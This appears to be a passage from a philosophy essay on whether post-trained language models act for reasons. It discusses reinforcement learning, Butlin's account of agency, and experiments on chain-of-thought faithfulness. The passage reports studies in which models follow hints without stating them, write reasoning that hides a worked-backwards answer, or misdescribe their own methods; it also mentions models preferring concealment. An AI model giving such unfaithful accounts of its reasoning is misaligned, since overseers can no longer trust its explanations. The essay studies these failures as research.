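Where a goal came from is a poor test of whose goal it is. A new employee in an umbrella shop recommends umbrellas because the manager told him to. He may not care about this goal, and he forgets it when he goes home, but he still recommends umbrellas for a reason. Davidson's pro attitudes include social conventions, and they do not require approval. Shkolnikov appeals to Davidson's distinction between a reason that merely justifies an action and the reason that explains it, but that distinction doesn't depend on where the reason came from. Shkolnikov also mentions bacteria as simple systems that have objectives, and those objectives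 came from natural selection.

Unlike the script reader, the employee can use the goal to work out what to say. When a customer says that she already has an umbrella, he can suggest a smaller one for her handbag, while the script reader has nothing to add. In Shkolnikov's tests, the models were closer to the script reader. Their preference for concealment rose by 48 and 24 points when they were given that tactic as well as the objective, so the objective alone led them to it much less often.

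Other conditions on ownership concern responsibility, as with Keshet's demand for endorsement, or autonomy, as with Barandiaran and Almendros's demand for self-generated norms. An employee who resents his instructions might meet neither demand and still act on the instructions. On the causal theory, the goal he is given counts as his if it combines with his own beliefs to produce behaviour that serves it.

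An experimenter could look for this by giving a model a character whose beliefs would harm the user. Suppose the model is playing a Victorian aunt who thinks a soaking is good for the lungs, and the user says that, outside the role-play, she is recovering from pneumonia and about to walk home in the rain. A model that only works out what the aunt would say will tell her to go, whereas one that has the goal of keeping the user well should drop the role and tell her to wait.

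A sceptic could reply that the model has merely switched to playing the Assistant, a character who would give the same advice. But suppose this character appears whenever a real person's health is at stake, uses everything the model has learned, and finds another solution when the first one fails. Doing this much was enough for the ghostwriter to make the mayor's goal her own. The sceptic would have to say what else the model needs for the goal to be its own, and why the ghostwriter has it.

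## Whether post-training makes outputs depend on their consequences

A ghostwriter who sees how audiences react to her speeches drops the jokes that get no laughs, and after some years she writes as she does partly because of what her earlier speeches achieved. A base model was not shaped by the effects of its earlier outputs, because it learned only by predicting other people's text. The sceptic's premise about next-token prediction therefore describes a base model's training fairly well, but most people who use chatbots are using post-trained models.

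*Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that a post-trained model has the same architecture as its base model and differs only in the values of its weights. It still produces text by next-token prediction, but post-training changes which outputs are more likely.

### Two training signals

In pre-training, each adjustment to the weights follows this rule:

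change in weights ∝ ∇ log P(the token that came next in the data)

Here ∝ means "is proportional to", P is the probability given the text so far, and ∇ is the direction of change in the weights that raises the logarithm of P fastest. The rule does not depend on whether the token was true or useful. If someone wrote "leave your umbrella" under a storm forecast as a joke, training on that line makes "leave" more likely.

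Reinforcement learning starts from text that the model itself has produced:

change in weights ∝ (reward − expected reward) × ∇ log P(the model's own output)

Suppose a model answers the umbrella question four times, and a scoring program gives one answer a reward of 1 and the others 0. The average, 0.25, can serve as the expected reward. The successful answer gets a factor of 0.75 and becomes more likely, while the other three get −0.25 and become less likely. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) use this version in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* and point out that the model learns nothing from a group of answers if all succeed or all fail, since every factor is then zero.

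When developers post-train a model on example conversations, they still use the first rule, not the second, and apply it to more carefully chosen text. The model learns from what a good adviser wrote, not from the results of its own advice, so the sceptic's premise fits this stage as well as it fits pre-training.

Training on ratings does make outputs depend on a consequence, namely the score they receive. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) describes the usual method. Developers first train a separate model to predict which of two texts a person would prefer, then train the language model to produce text that the preference model scores highly. The score is assigned before anyone acts on the text, so advice that sounds sensible can score well even if following it leaves the user soaked by rain.

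When a model is trained on long tasks, it has to deal with the effects of its own outputs. A coding agent edits a file, runs a test, reads the error message and tries again, and its reward depends on whether the program works at the end. *instrumentality makes agents agenty*, a post on LessWrong, argues that this is why some systems seem more like agents than others. If a game gives no reward until a player has taken thousands of steps, a system that learns to play it well must learn to take steps that bring no immediate reward. Training that grades every prediction immediately does not favour such steps.

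### Butlin on outputs as means

The philosopher Patrick Butlin thinks this difference separates agents from other systems. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022), he starts from Dretske's theory of action and offers AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier trained on labelled pictures, as a counterexample. AlexNet may have an internal pattern that correlates with pandas, which training connected to the label "panda" because of that correlation. That is enough for an action on Dretske's theory, but Butlin argues that AlexNet is not an agent because it pursues no goal. Its labels do not affect which picture comes next, and its training takes only the current picture into account.

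He contrasts AlexNet with a system that learned to play Atari games from the score. This system estimates how many points will eventually follow from each move. After a move, it adjusts the estimate in the direction of an error:

error = points just scored + discount × estimated value of the best next move − old estimate

Suppose a move scores nothing but leads to a position where the best move has an estimated value of 10. If the discount is 0.9 and the first move's old estimated value is 4, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 4 = 5, so the estimate goes up. The system can come to favour a move because of the position it leads to, even if the move itself earns no points.

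Butlin calls this sensitivity to instrumental value, and holds that a system is an agent only if a learning process with this sensitivity produces some of its outputs. On this view, base models are not agents. Their outputs in training never affected their later inputs, so they could not learn to write a word because of what it would make possible. A base model that looked ahead to later words only to predict the next word better would still not be an agent.

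According to *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of lecture slides about a paper Butlin published in 2024, his later verdicts are more generous. He treats base models as borderline, because a model might learn systematically from the text in its context. Chatbots trained on ratings qualify, but he notes that the training usually scores individual replies rather than whole conversations. A chatbot may therefore have learned to choose words that improve the current reply, but not to ask a question because the answer will help three turns later.

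Butlin is more confident about systems that add a memory to a language model. One is a simulated town with 25 characters, in which software records what each character has seen and puts the relevant memories and goals into the model's next prompt. A character with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party invited others and collected their suggestions. Butlin's clearest case is Reflexion, in which a model evaluates its own attempts and uses the results in later ones.

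Butlin still doubts that such systems have desires. Warren Quinn imagined a man in a state that makes him turn on radios, although he sees nothing good about their being on. Butlin thinks a real desire must play a part in practical reasoning and must come from a process that tends to make the agent's desires fit together. The characters in the town fail the second condition because designers fix their goals. But Davidson's pro attitudes include even a lifelong urge to drink a can of paint, so a goal that isn't a desire in Butlin's sense could still be the pro attitude in a primary reason.

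Butlin also says that actions are outputs "caused in the right way", but for him the right way depends on how the system learned. A system that plays Atari games remains an agent after engineers freeze its weights. A second system trained to copy its moves from labelled examples is not an agent, even if it plays identically.

This is hard to combine with the causal theory of action. If the two systems happened to end up with exactly the same weights, the same states would cause the same moves by the same route. Unless their histories gave those states different contents, either both systems would act for a reason or neither would. Butlin objects that theories about present causes have trouble distinguishing AlexNet from the Atari player, since neither does much reasoning before it responds. But the Atari player, unlike AlexNet, estimates what will follow from each move, and that estimate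 is a present cause. Reinforcement learning may be a good way to produce reason states without being part of what makes an output an action.

### Choosing among imitations

A sceptic can accept both formulas but deny that the second makes much difference, because reinforcement learning may only select from what the base model would have written anyway.

Korbak and colleagues provide the mathematics for this objection. Developers who train on ratings often add a penalty for drifting away from the base model, so that the training maximises

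average reward − β × distance from the base model

The weight β determines how much the penalty counts, and the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Korbak and colleagues show that the best possible result is

new probability = base probability × e^(reward ÷ β) ÷ Z

where Z is whatever number makes the new probabilities add up to one.

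Suppose a base model continues a rainy forecast with one of two replies. With probability 0.8 it tells the user to leave her umbrella behind, and with probability 0.2 it tells her to take it. The rewards are 0 and 1, respectively, and β is 0.5. The first reply gets a weight of 0.8 × e⁰ = 0.8, and the second gets 0.2 × e² ≈ 1.48. Dividing each weight by their sum, 2.28, gives new probabilities of about 0.35 and 0.65. The good advice is now more likely, but only because the formula multiplied the probability it already had. A reply with a base probability of zero would stay at zero whatever its reward.

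Korbak and colleagues compare this to updating a belief, with the base model as the starting point and the reward as evidence. A similar method leaves the base model unchanged, discards its unacceptable replies and samples again. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a proof that extends the result from single replies to whole sequences of steps. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) uses the same result to describe a model trained with the penalty as an approximation of the pre-trained predictor updated on the reward.

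The sceptic might compare the developer to a newspaper editor who prints only the sensible letters, which improves the letters page without giving any of the writers better reasons. If a base model's advice expresses the reasons of the speakers it imitates, a post-trained model's advice may just express the reasons of better-chosen speakers.

The result is limited to the ideal outcome of training with a penalty, and some developers use no penalty. *Conditioning Predictive Models* adds that, in practice, an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has drifted a certain distance. According to Korbak and colleagues, the ideal outcome without either restraint is a model that produces only the highest-scoring text, however varied the base model was.

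A more basic problem for the objection is that the formula specifies the probabilities of outputs but not their causes. An editor works outside the letter writers, whereas training changes the weights inside the model. In the simplified model, the rain state *r* gave "take" a score of 2 + *r* and "leave" a score of 2 − *r*. If raters reward advice that fits the weather, and β is again 0.5, the formula raises the probability of "take" in the rain from 0.88 to 0.98. Training could achieve this by doubling the effect of *r*, giving scores of 2 + 2*r* and 2 − 2*r*, which would make the advice depend more on the rain state. But training could also leave the effect of *r* unchanged and add a shortcut from the word "rain" to the word "take". Both models would give the same advice on ordinary forecasts, and only an intervention would distinguish them.

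Under the same formula, a reason can become less important. Suppose the raters reward "take" in any weather. The probability of "take" rises to 0.98 in rain, but it also rises from 0.12 to 0.50 in sunshine. With a smaller β, both probabilities approach 1, and the model's belief about the weather has almost no effect on its output, as with the umbrella shop's chatbot.

So reweighting may or may not change the causal route, but it does not make a non-deviant route deviant. If a state caused the base model's advice because of what the state is about, it can still do so after post-training makes that advice more frequent. The editor objection works only if the sceptic has already shown that the base model had no reasons of its own.

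### Strategies the base model almost never produced

The comparison with an editor also assumes that the base model already produces some sensible outputs to select from. To find out whether post-training created an ability or only brought it out, *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) recommends checking whether the base model can already show the behaviour when given many more attempts. Reweighting can make a rare success common, so anyone who looked only at first attempts would think the ability was new.

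Some of the evidence favours selection. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) discusses a pattern Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 in models trained by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. These models beat their base models on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when given enough attempts per problem. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a small version of this pattern, in which accuracy on the first attempt rose by about two percentage points while the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts fell by about three.

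*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) reports a clearer case of something new. The researchers trained a small model on puzzles in which a string of letters shrinks by fixed rules, such as replacing "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". The pre-training text applied one rule at a time. They then rewarded the model for reducing a string to the right letter, and made some problems too long to solve one rule at a time within the length limit. On the two hardest groups of problems, the base model failed in all of its 1,024 attempts per problem. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine rules, such as turning "bae" straight into "a", and it reused these combinations on new problems.

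They compared this with training the model to predict its own successful attempts. That method helped more at first, then levelled off, because it copied everything in a successful attempt, including invalid steps that happened not to prevent success. Reinforcement learning also lowers the probability of failed attempts, so a step becomes more likely only if it is more common in successes than in failures. This removes some of the luck, which matters if acting for a reason requires skill. Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar effect in Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model. It learned to simplify logical circuits in ways it had rarely produced in 1,024 attempts before the training.

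The reweighting formula can allow for this. For example, if a solution has ten steps and the base model gives each correct step a probability of 0.3, it completes the solution about six times in a million. Raising each probability to 0.9 makes it succeed about 35% of the time. But calling the result a selection among imitations would be misleading. Nobody in the pre-training text had combined the rules in this way, so the model was not reproducing a step that some author took for a reason. The model may or may not now have had its own reason for taking that step, since a useful combination of rules could also be a mere habit.

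### The same model before and after

To see what reinforcement learning does to a choice, it helps to know both what the model learned to predict and what would have been best. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues arranged this with a game in which a player has to open a chest. The key normally works 80% of the time. In one version, 5% of chests have changed so that only a hammer will open them. After the key has failed twice, the probability that the chest has changed is

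0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2²) ≈ 0.57

The hammer therefore has a 57% chance of working, and another try with the key has about a 34% chance (0.43 × 0.8). A player who wants to open the chest should use the hammer.

The researchers pre-trained small models on games by a scripted player that switched to the hammer with a probability equal to its belief that the chest had changed. After two failures, the player switched 57% of the time, and the base models closely matched this at 56%. Reinforcement learning raised the models' rate to 77%. After only one failure, when the key is still the better choice, it lowered their use of the hammer from 22% to 10%. In both cases, reinforcement learning moved the models towards the tool that was more likely to work.

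Post-training could also make the models use the hammer less. When the pre-training games almost never showed a timely switch, the models seldom tried the hammer and so seldom got a reward for it, while they kept getting rewards for using the key. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned to switch at one of the levels of rarity where none had before. The outputs had come to depend on consequences, but only on those of actions the models had tried often enough.

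Margaret Li and colleagues described a more general trade-off in 2024. According to LawZero's *Goals Without Authors*, they found that reinforcement learning makes a model less faithful to the full range of human text and more like a coherent agent that strategises to achieve its goals. LawZero, which is developing an alternative to such models, thinks that they first become goal-directed by imitating people who have goals, and that reinforcement learning then strengthens this tendency.

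Comparisons of models' internal states suggest that post-training changes some representations more than others. Du (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, found that the direction separating true statements from false ones was very similar before and after post-training, while the direction related to refusing requests was different. This fits the idea that a model gets most of its beliefs from pre-training, and that post-training has more effect on what it does with them. *Represented but misread* (2026) cites earlier studies in which most representations carried over and further training tended to strengthen existing mechanisms.

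*Same Outcome, Different Readout* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about value. The researchers had a version of Qwen3-4B move through a maze described in text. At a fixed point, a wind carried the model to a square worth either +15 or −15 points, and in some games an announcement three steps earlier revealed the square's value. The model moved differently after good and bad announcements. The researchers found a pattern in its internal states that distinguished good outcomes from bad ones, and removed it at three layers to test whether the moves depended on it.

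The model relied on the pattern more after reinforcement learning in mazes. Before the training, removing the pattern reduced the difference between the model's moves after good and bad announcements by only 2%. Afterwards, removing it reduced the difference by 19%. The pattern also became more closely related to the points still available. In a statistical prediction of those points, its share of the explained variation rose from 3% to 38%. Before the training, the pattern was close to an idle reason, since pushing the model's internal states along it could change some moves, but the model hardly relied on it when left alone.

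This result comes from one training run, and a second run with different settings increased the pattern's contribution much less. The pattern depended on how the model had learned of an outcome as well as on whether the outcome was good. Because the model could not prevent the wind, the experiment could not show it choosing a move to reach the good square or avoid the bad one.

### Past success and present expectation

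A model might write "take an umbrella" because such advice earned high rewards in training, or because it expects the user to stay dry if she takes one. Reinforcement learning ensures at most that past rewards helped to shape the output. The causal theory concerns what produces the output now, and the past rewards may have left only a trigger that responds to forecasts of rain, without any state that represents staying dry.

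A driver who brakes at a red light without thinking may still do so because she wants to avoid a crash and believes braking will help. But the fact that she once got into trouble for not braking does not by itself mean that she brakes for this reason.

Psychologists use outcome devaluation to distinguish habits from goal-directed behaviour. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) describes it as a test of sensitivity to an outcome's current value. Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for sugar, and an experimenter then makes sugar repulsive to it. If the rat still presses as often as before, its pressing is a habit, but if it stops at once, its pressing was goal-directed.

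The Atari player would probably fail such a test. It stores a single number for each move, so if a prize began to lose it points, it would still favour the move that leads to the prize until further play corrected the number. Butlin also describes a program called R-Max, which keeps one table of where each action leads and another of the reward in each place, and uses them to work out consequences several steps ahead before it acts. If an experimenter changed the reward in the second table, R-Max could choose a different route straight away.

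R-Max has a counterpart to each half of a primary reason. One table gives the expected results of its actions, the other gives the value of each result, and R-Max chooses using both. Butlin (2023) argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that systems which search ahead with a model of their environment are capable of something we can reasonably call action for reasons. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) likewise count the ability to assign expected values to possible behaviours, and to choose on that basis, among the capacities that make up agency.

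The results so far for language models are consistent with both explanations. In one of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' runs, the model never tried the alternative tool on one kind of obstacle during reinforcement learning, yet its probability of switching to that tool on that obstacle rose by 93 percentage points. The model had clearly learned something more general than a response to each obstacle. What it learned could be an expectation that the other tool will work, or a general habit of changing tools after a failure. The game always rewarded escaping the room, so the results don't show what the model would do if escaping became undesirable.

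*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested whether a promised outcome affects how well a model works. Seven post-trained models wrote essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and translated from Chinese. Each did the same task twice, with prompts that differed only in what they said would happen if it succeeded, such as how many members of some species would survive. Judges who did not know about the promises compared the two pieces of work. The models did not do better work when promised outcomes they preferred. This counts against the idea that such models generally work for whatever they expect their success to bring about. It does not show that they expect their success to have no consequences, because a model that always does its best would also do no better when promised an outcome it preferred.

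A devaluation test for the umbrella advice would keep the forecast the same and change what the user wants. She might say that she wants to get soaked because she is rehearsing a scene in which her character arrives drenched. A model with only a habit of recommending umbrellas in the rain should still recommend one, while a model that expects an umbrella to keep her dry, and aims at what she wants, should tell her to leave it behind. Even then, the experimenter would have to change the model's states that represent the rain and her wish, because post-training might have included enough similar requests to create a second habit. A model that writes before it answers may also write that an umbrella would keep her dry and that she doesn't want to be. That would be a simple form of searching ahead if the written words affect the advice.

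## Whether written reasons produce the answer

Suppose a reasoning model writes that the user wants to arrive drenched for her rehearsal and that an umbrella would keep her dry, and then tells her to leave the umbrella at home. These sentences seem to state the reason for the advice, and they could also be a cause of it, because the model processes them before it answers.

If the written reason is good in the causal theory's sense, the model gives this advice because of the content of those sentences. If it had written that she wanted to stay dry, it would have recommended the umbrella. The written reason is idle if the advice was already determined and would have been the same whatever the model wrote. The reason is deviant if the text affects the answer in a way unrelated to its content. For example, extra tokens give the network more computation steps, so a model might conceivably give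 better advice after writing three irrelevant sentences.

A reason state has to be internal, so a written sentence isn't one. But when the model processes the sentence, it can form an internal state that represents the user's wish. Experimenters have mostly tested the text because it is much easier to edit than the internal states.

### Reasoning moved from one decision to another

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. The model had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal on a nine-by-nine grid drawn in text. At each step it received the whole grid and was told whether it had the key, but it had no record of its earlier moves. It wrote out its reasoning and then moved left, right, up or down.

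The "belief-action gap" measures how far a move departs from what the model seems to believe and value. The researchers used probes to estimate its beliefs about its position, the key and the door, and inferred from its moves how much it valued each situation. Then they calculated

gap = expected value of the best move − expected value of the actual move

using the estimated beliefs for both. In an invented example from the paper, going up is worth 3.95 and going right is worth 2.47, so an agent that goes right has a gap of 1.48.

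Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.47 when the model had to move immediately and 0.27 when it could reason first. Yet the probes' estimates of its beliefs became less certain after reasoning, so writing may have helped the model act on its beliefs rather than form more precise ones. The measure is rough, though. In situations left out of the fitting, the inferred values predicted only 29% of moves before reasoning and 45% after, compared with 25% for guessing.

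The researchers tested the effect of the text more directly and found that it influenced the model's choice of move. They gave the model the grid from one decision with part of the reasoning it had written for another, which had led to a different move, and made it choose at once. In 396 such pairs, the move from the reasoning's original decision had an average probability of about 0.60 to 0.67, depending on how much of the reasoning they used, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the move from the grid's original decision.

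In another test, they interrupted the reasoning at 240 points and added a sentence in which the model double-checks and concludes that its second choice is correct. While the model was undecided, this nearly always changed its preferred move. When the move it would eventually make already had a probability of at least 0.95, the sentence changed the preference in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence of similar form, which named no move, changed it in only 9.6%, so most of the effect came from the sentence's content rather than from adding text.

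However, the added sentence gave a conclusion without a reason. Perhaps naming a move makes the model more likely to choose it. A better test would be to write that there is a wall on the left and see whether the model stops going left. Repeating a named move can't be the whole explanation, because in ordinary reasoning the probability of the eventual move rose from 0.35 to 0.92 even when the researchers counted only the text before the model first considered a move by name.

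The model mostly followed the transplanted reasoning even though it was about a different situation, a mismatch that a person would normally notice. Telling the model to disregard the reasoning changed its move in only 5.8% of cases. In three other cases, the model tried to walk into a wall, although it correctly reported, when asked separately, that the wall blocked its way. At least in those decisions, the belief did not control the move.

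### Mistakes in the middle

Okcu and colleagues required an immediate choice, so the model had no chance to detect a problem. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, gave models that chance by changing one step in reasoning that had led to a correct answer, deleting everything after it and letting the models continue. The rhyme experiments included no such disruption.

Sometimes the model pointed out the mistake and recovered, which is correction in Frankfurt's sense. How often this happened is unclear, because the count depended heavily on the instructions given to the model that classified the results. Wrong answers were easier to count. Gemma 2 9B answered wrongly after 4% of the changes on school arithmetic, 22% on a general knowledge test and 41% on a harder set of reasoning tasks. Changing a number led to a wrong answer 16 times as often in the multi-step arithmetic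 from the harder set as in the school problems.

Written steps therefore seem to matter most when a model can't easily find the answer without them. On easy problems they may not affect the answer, but getting the same answer after a step is removed does not prove this. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that still answers 12 after researchers delete "144 = 12 × 12" from its working for the square root of 144. The model may have several routes to the answer and use another when one is blocked. If a rock breaks a window just before a second rock would have, the first rock still broke it. Similarly, the written step might have produced the answer in the original run even though the model could have reached it without that step.

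### Reasoning after the answer has settled

In the grid, the model's preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. In the 753 decisions where the model wrote an explicit conclusion, its preferred move almost always settled before that conclusion, typically by more than 500 tokens.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the same thing in mathematics, logic puzzles and graduate-level science questions. They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and a Gemma 4 model with 26 billion parameters, using only problems that the model got wrong without reasoning. They cut off each piece of reasoning after every sentence, made the model answer, and recorded its confidence in that answer.

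Confidence usually jumped at a single sentence, which Scalena and colleagues call the commitment boundary. For gpt-oss-20b on mathematics problems, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times as large as the next largest. The Gemma model often reached the boundary after only 13 to 23% of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68%. The models then kept writing, often expressing doubts or rechecking their work, but their answers hardly changed. Scalena and colleagues call this later text epiphenomenal, meaning it has little or no effect on the answer.

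Before the boundary, however, models often became fairly confident of one answer and then replaced it with another. The researchers also slightly altered a fifth of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on a set of competition problems. The model kept its answer in 61% of runs when they altered numbers before the boundary and removed everything after it, compared with 95% when they altered only numbers after the boundary.

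Some of the later text may check the answer without changing it. Someone who adds up a bill twice and gets the same total keeps her answer, but she would have changed it if the totals had differed. Frankfurt's driver likewise guides a coasting car without touching the wheel, because he would steer if he needed to. Cutting off the reasoning cannot distinguish a check that finds no error from text that checks nothing, because the answer stays the same in both cases.

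Altering the text is more informative. When the researchers changed half of the later numbers, the model gave a different answer in 28% of runs, so the later text could still affect the answer. But randomly altered numbers might just confuse the model. To find out whether it was checking, an experimenter would have to leave a genuine mistake before the boundary, add a sentence after the boundary that points it out, and see whether the model gives the corrected answer. Scalena and colleagues warn that the later text may have other uses, such as helping the model answer follow-up questions.

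### Influences that models leave out

Written reasoning can also omit something that affected the answer. Turpin and colleagues showed this in 2023 with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. Barez and colleagues recount one test in which Turpin's team reordered the options in the prompt's multiple-choice examples so that the right answer was always in the same position. The models then often chose that position on a new question, even when the answer there was wrong. Biases of this kind lowered accuracy by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. The models wrote detailed arguments for their wrong answers and never mentioned the order of the options.

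In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested reasoning models with six kinds of hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

Later results vary widely. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open models with similar hints and found that they mentioned an influential hint in 40 to 90% of cases, depending on the model. DeepSeek-R1 mentioned it in 75%, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit or the judging more lenient. All the models mentioned hints much less often in their final answers than in their reasoning, with averages of about 29% and 88% by a rough keyword count. A user who sees only the final answer may therefore miss a reason the model wrote down.

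Models also seem less likely to use a hint without mentioning it when they have to work out what it means. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) reports tests of eleven models with hints hidden in puzzles, such as a long multiplication. The models followed these hints without saying so in at most 30% of cases.

If a hint changes a model's answer and the written reasoning omits the hint, the stated reasons are not the whole cause of the answer. The model may still have acted for a reason, because the hint can provide one. Suppose the hint is that a professor thinks the answer is B, which is evidence for B. If the model represents the professor as likely to be right, has the goal of answering correctly, and chooses B because of both, it has acted for a reason and failed to report it.

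Barez and colleagues describe a case from Anthropic's research on Claude. A prompt contained a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote what appeared to be an ordinary calculation, but its internal states showed that it had worked backwards from the hint, producing the intermediate value 0.8 because that value would lead to 4. This is a problem for anyone who relies on the written explanation, which misrepresented how the model reached its answer. It is also a problem for the claim that the output had no reason behind it, since the model chose the step to fit the hinted answer.

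The stated reasons may be genuine causes as well. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, tested this by mixing prompts and reasoning. They took reasoning that a model had written after a hint but that did not mention the hint, and put it after the original question, without the hint. They then measured

effect through the text = P(hinted answer with the new reasoning) − P(hinted answer with the original reasoning)

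With the professor hint, the reasoning raised the probability of the hinted answer in all three small models tested, on all three sets of questions. In some cases, its effect was larger than the hint's direct effect. The program that checked for mentions of the hint was unreliable, so some of this reasoning may have mentioned the hint after all.

If the result holds, the hint led the model to write arguments for B, and those arguments helped produce the answer B. Similarly, a voter may look for arguments in a candidate's favour because she likes his face, and then vote for him because the arguments persuade her. She would be wrong to deny that his face influenced her vote, but the arguments influenced it too.

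### People who misreport their reasons

People also leave out influences when they explain their choices. In an experiment that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the rightmost pair. None of them gave its position as a reason, and when asked about it, almost all denied that it had mattered.

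The position of the stockings was a cause of the choice but not a reason for it, since being on the right does not make stockings better. But a shopper who chose that pair still did so because she wanted the best pair and believed this was it, and the position helps to explain that belief. Davidson's poisoner also misreports her reason, but the true explanation of her act is another reason, her wish to have the man out of the way.

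Models can go wrong in both ways. The order of the options in Turpin and colleagues' test may have worked like the position of the stockings, or the model may have treated the pattern as evidence about the right answer. Models can also misdescribe their methods. Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using stored patterns for numbers of roughly that size. When asked how it had done the sum, it described the school method of adding digit by digit and carrying. That account was false, but it doesn't show that the model ignored the numbers.

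The Othello and Dallas interventions did not rely on anything the models wrote about themselves. They therefore count against the objection that a model's account of itself is our only grounds for thinking it has reasons, whereas we have other grounds in the case of people. Misreporting gives us grounds to distrust a model's explanations, as we sometimes distrust people's, but it does not show that nothing the model does has a reason.

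### What would show that the selection is only statistical

Keshet's claim that reasoning models only select statistically is fair when applied to a system that generates several answers and keeps the most common one, because counting answers ignores the arguments for them. The claim does not fit a model that writes one chain of reasoning where changing a number changes the result.

Keshet also requires a model to stand by its reasons. In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad looked for this in a conversation with Claude Sonnet about banning AI companions. Claude had claimed that companions can give lonely people "genuine comfort". Muhammad then told it to suppose that long-term studies had found that they worsen mental health. Claude agreed that this would conflict with its claim, but treated the finding as hypothetical and never withdrew the claim. Muhammad concludes that Claude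 did not fully commit to its reasons. This is one short conversation, and Muhammad admits that people often gloss over such conflicts too. In any case, people can refuse to withdraw a discredited belief and still act on it, so a reason can affect an answer even without this kind of commitment.

Keshet's claim would gain support if answers depended on which words the reasoning contained but not on what those words meant together. An experimenter could write "she wants to be wet, not dry" in one version of the umbrella reasoning and "she wants to be dry, not wet" in another, so that the same words support opposite advice. The experimenter would also have to remove the user's statement of what she wants, so that the model could not rely on it. If the advice stayed the same, and similar swaps made no difference on hard problems across many models, the written reasons would be idle or deviant.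 If the model recommended the umbrella only in the second version, what the reasoning meant would have changed the answer.
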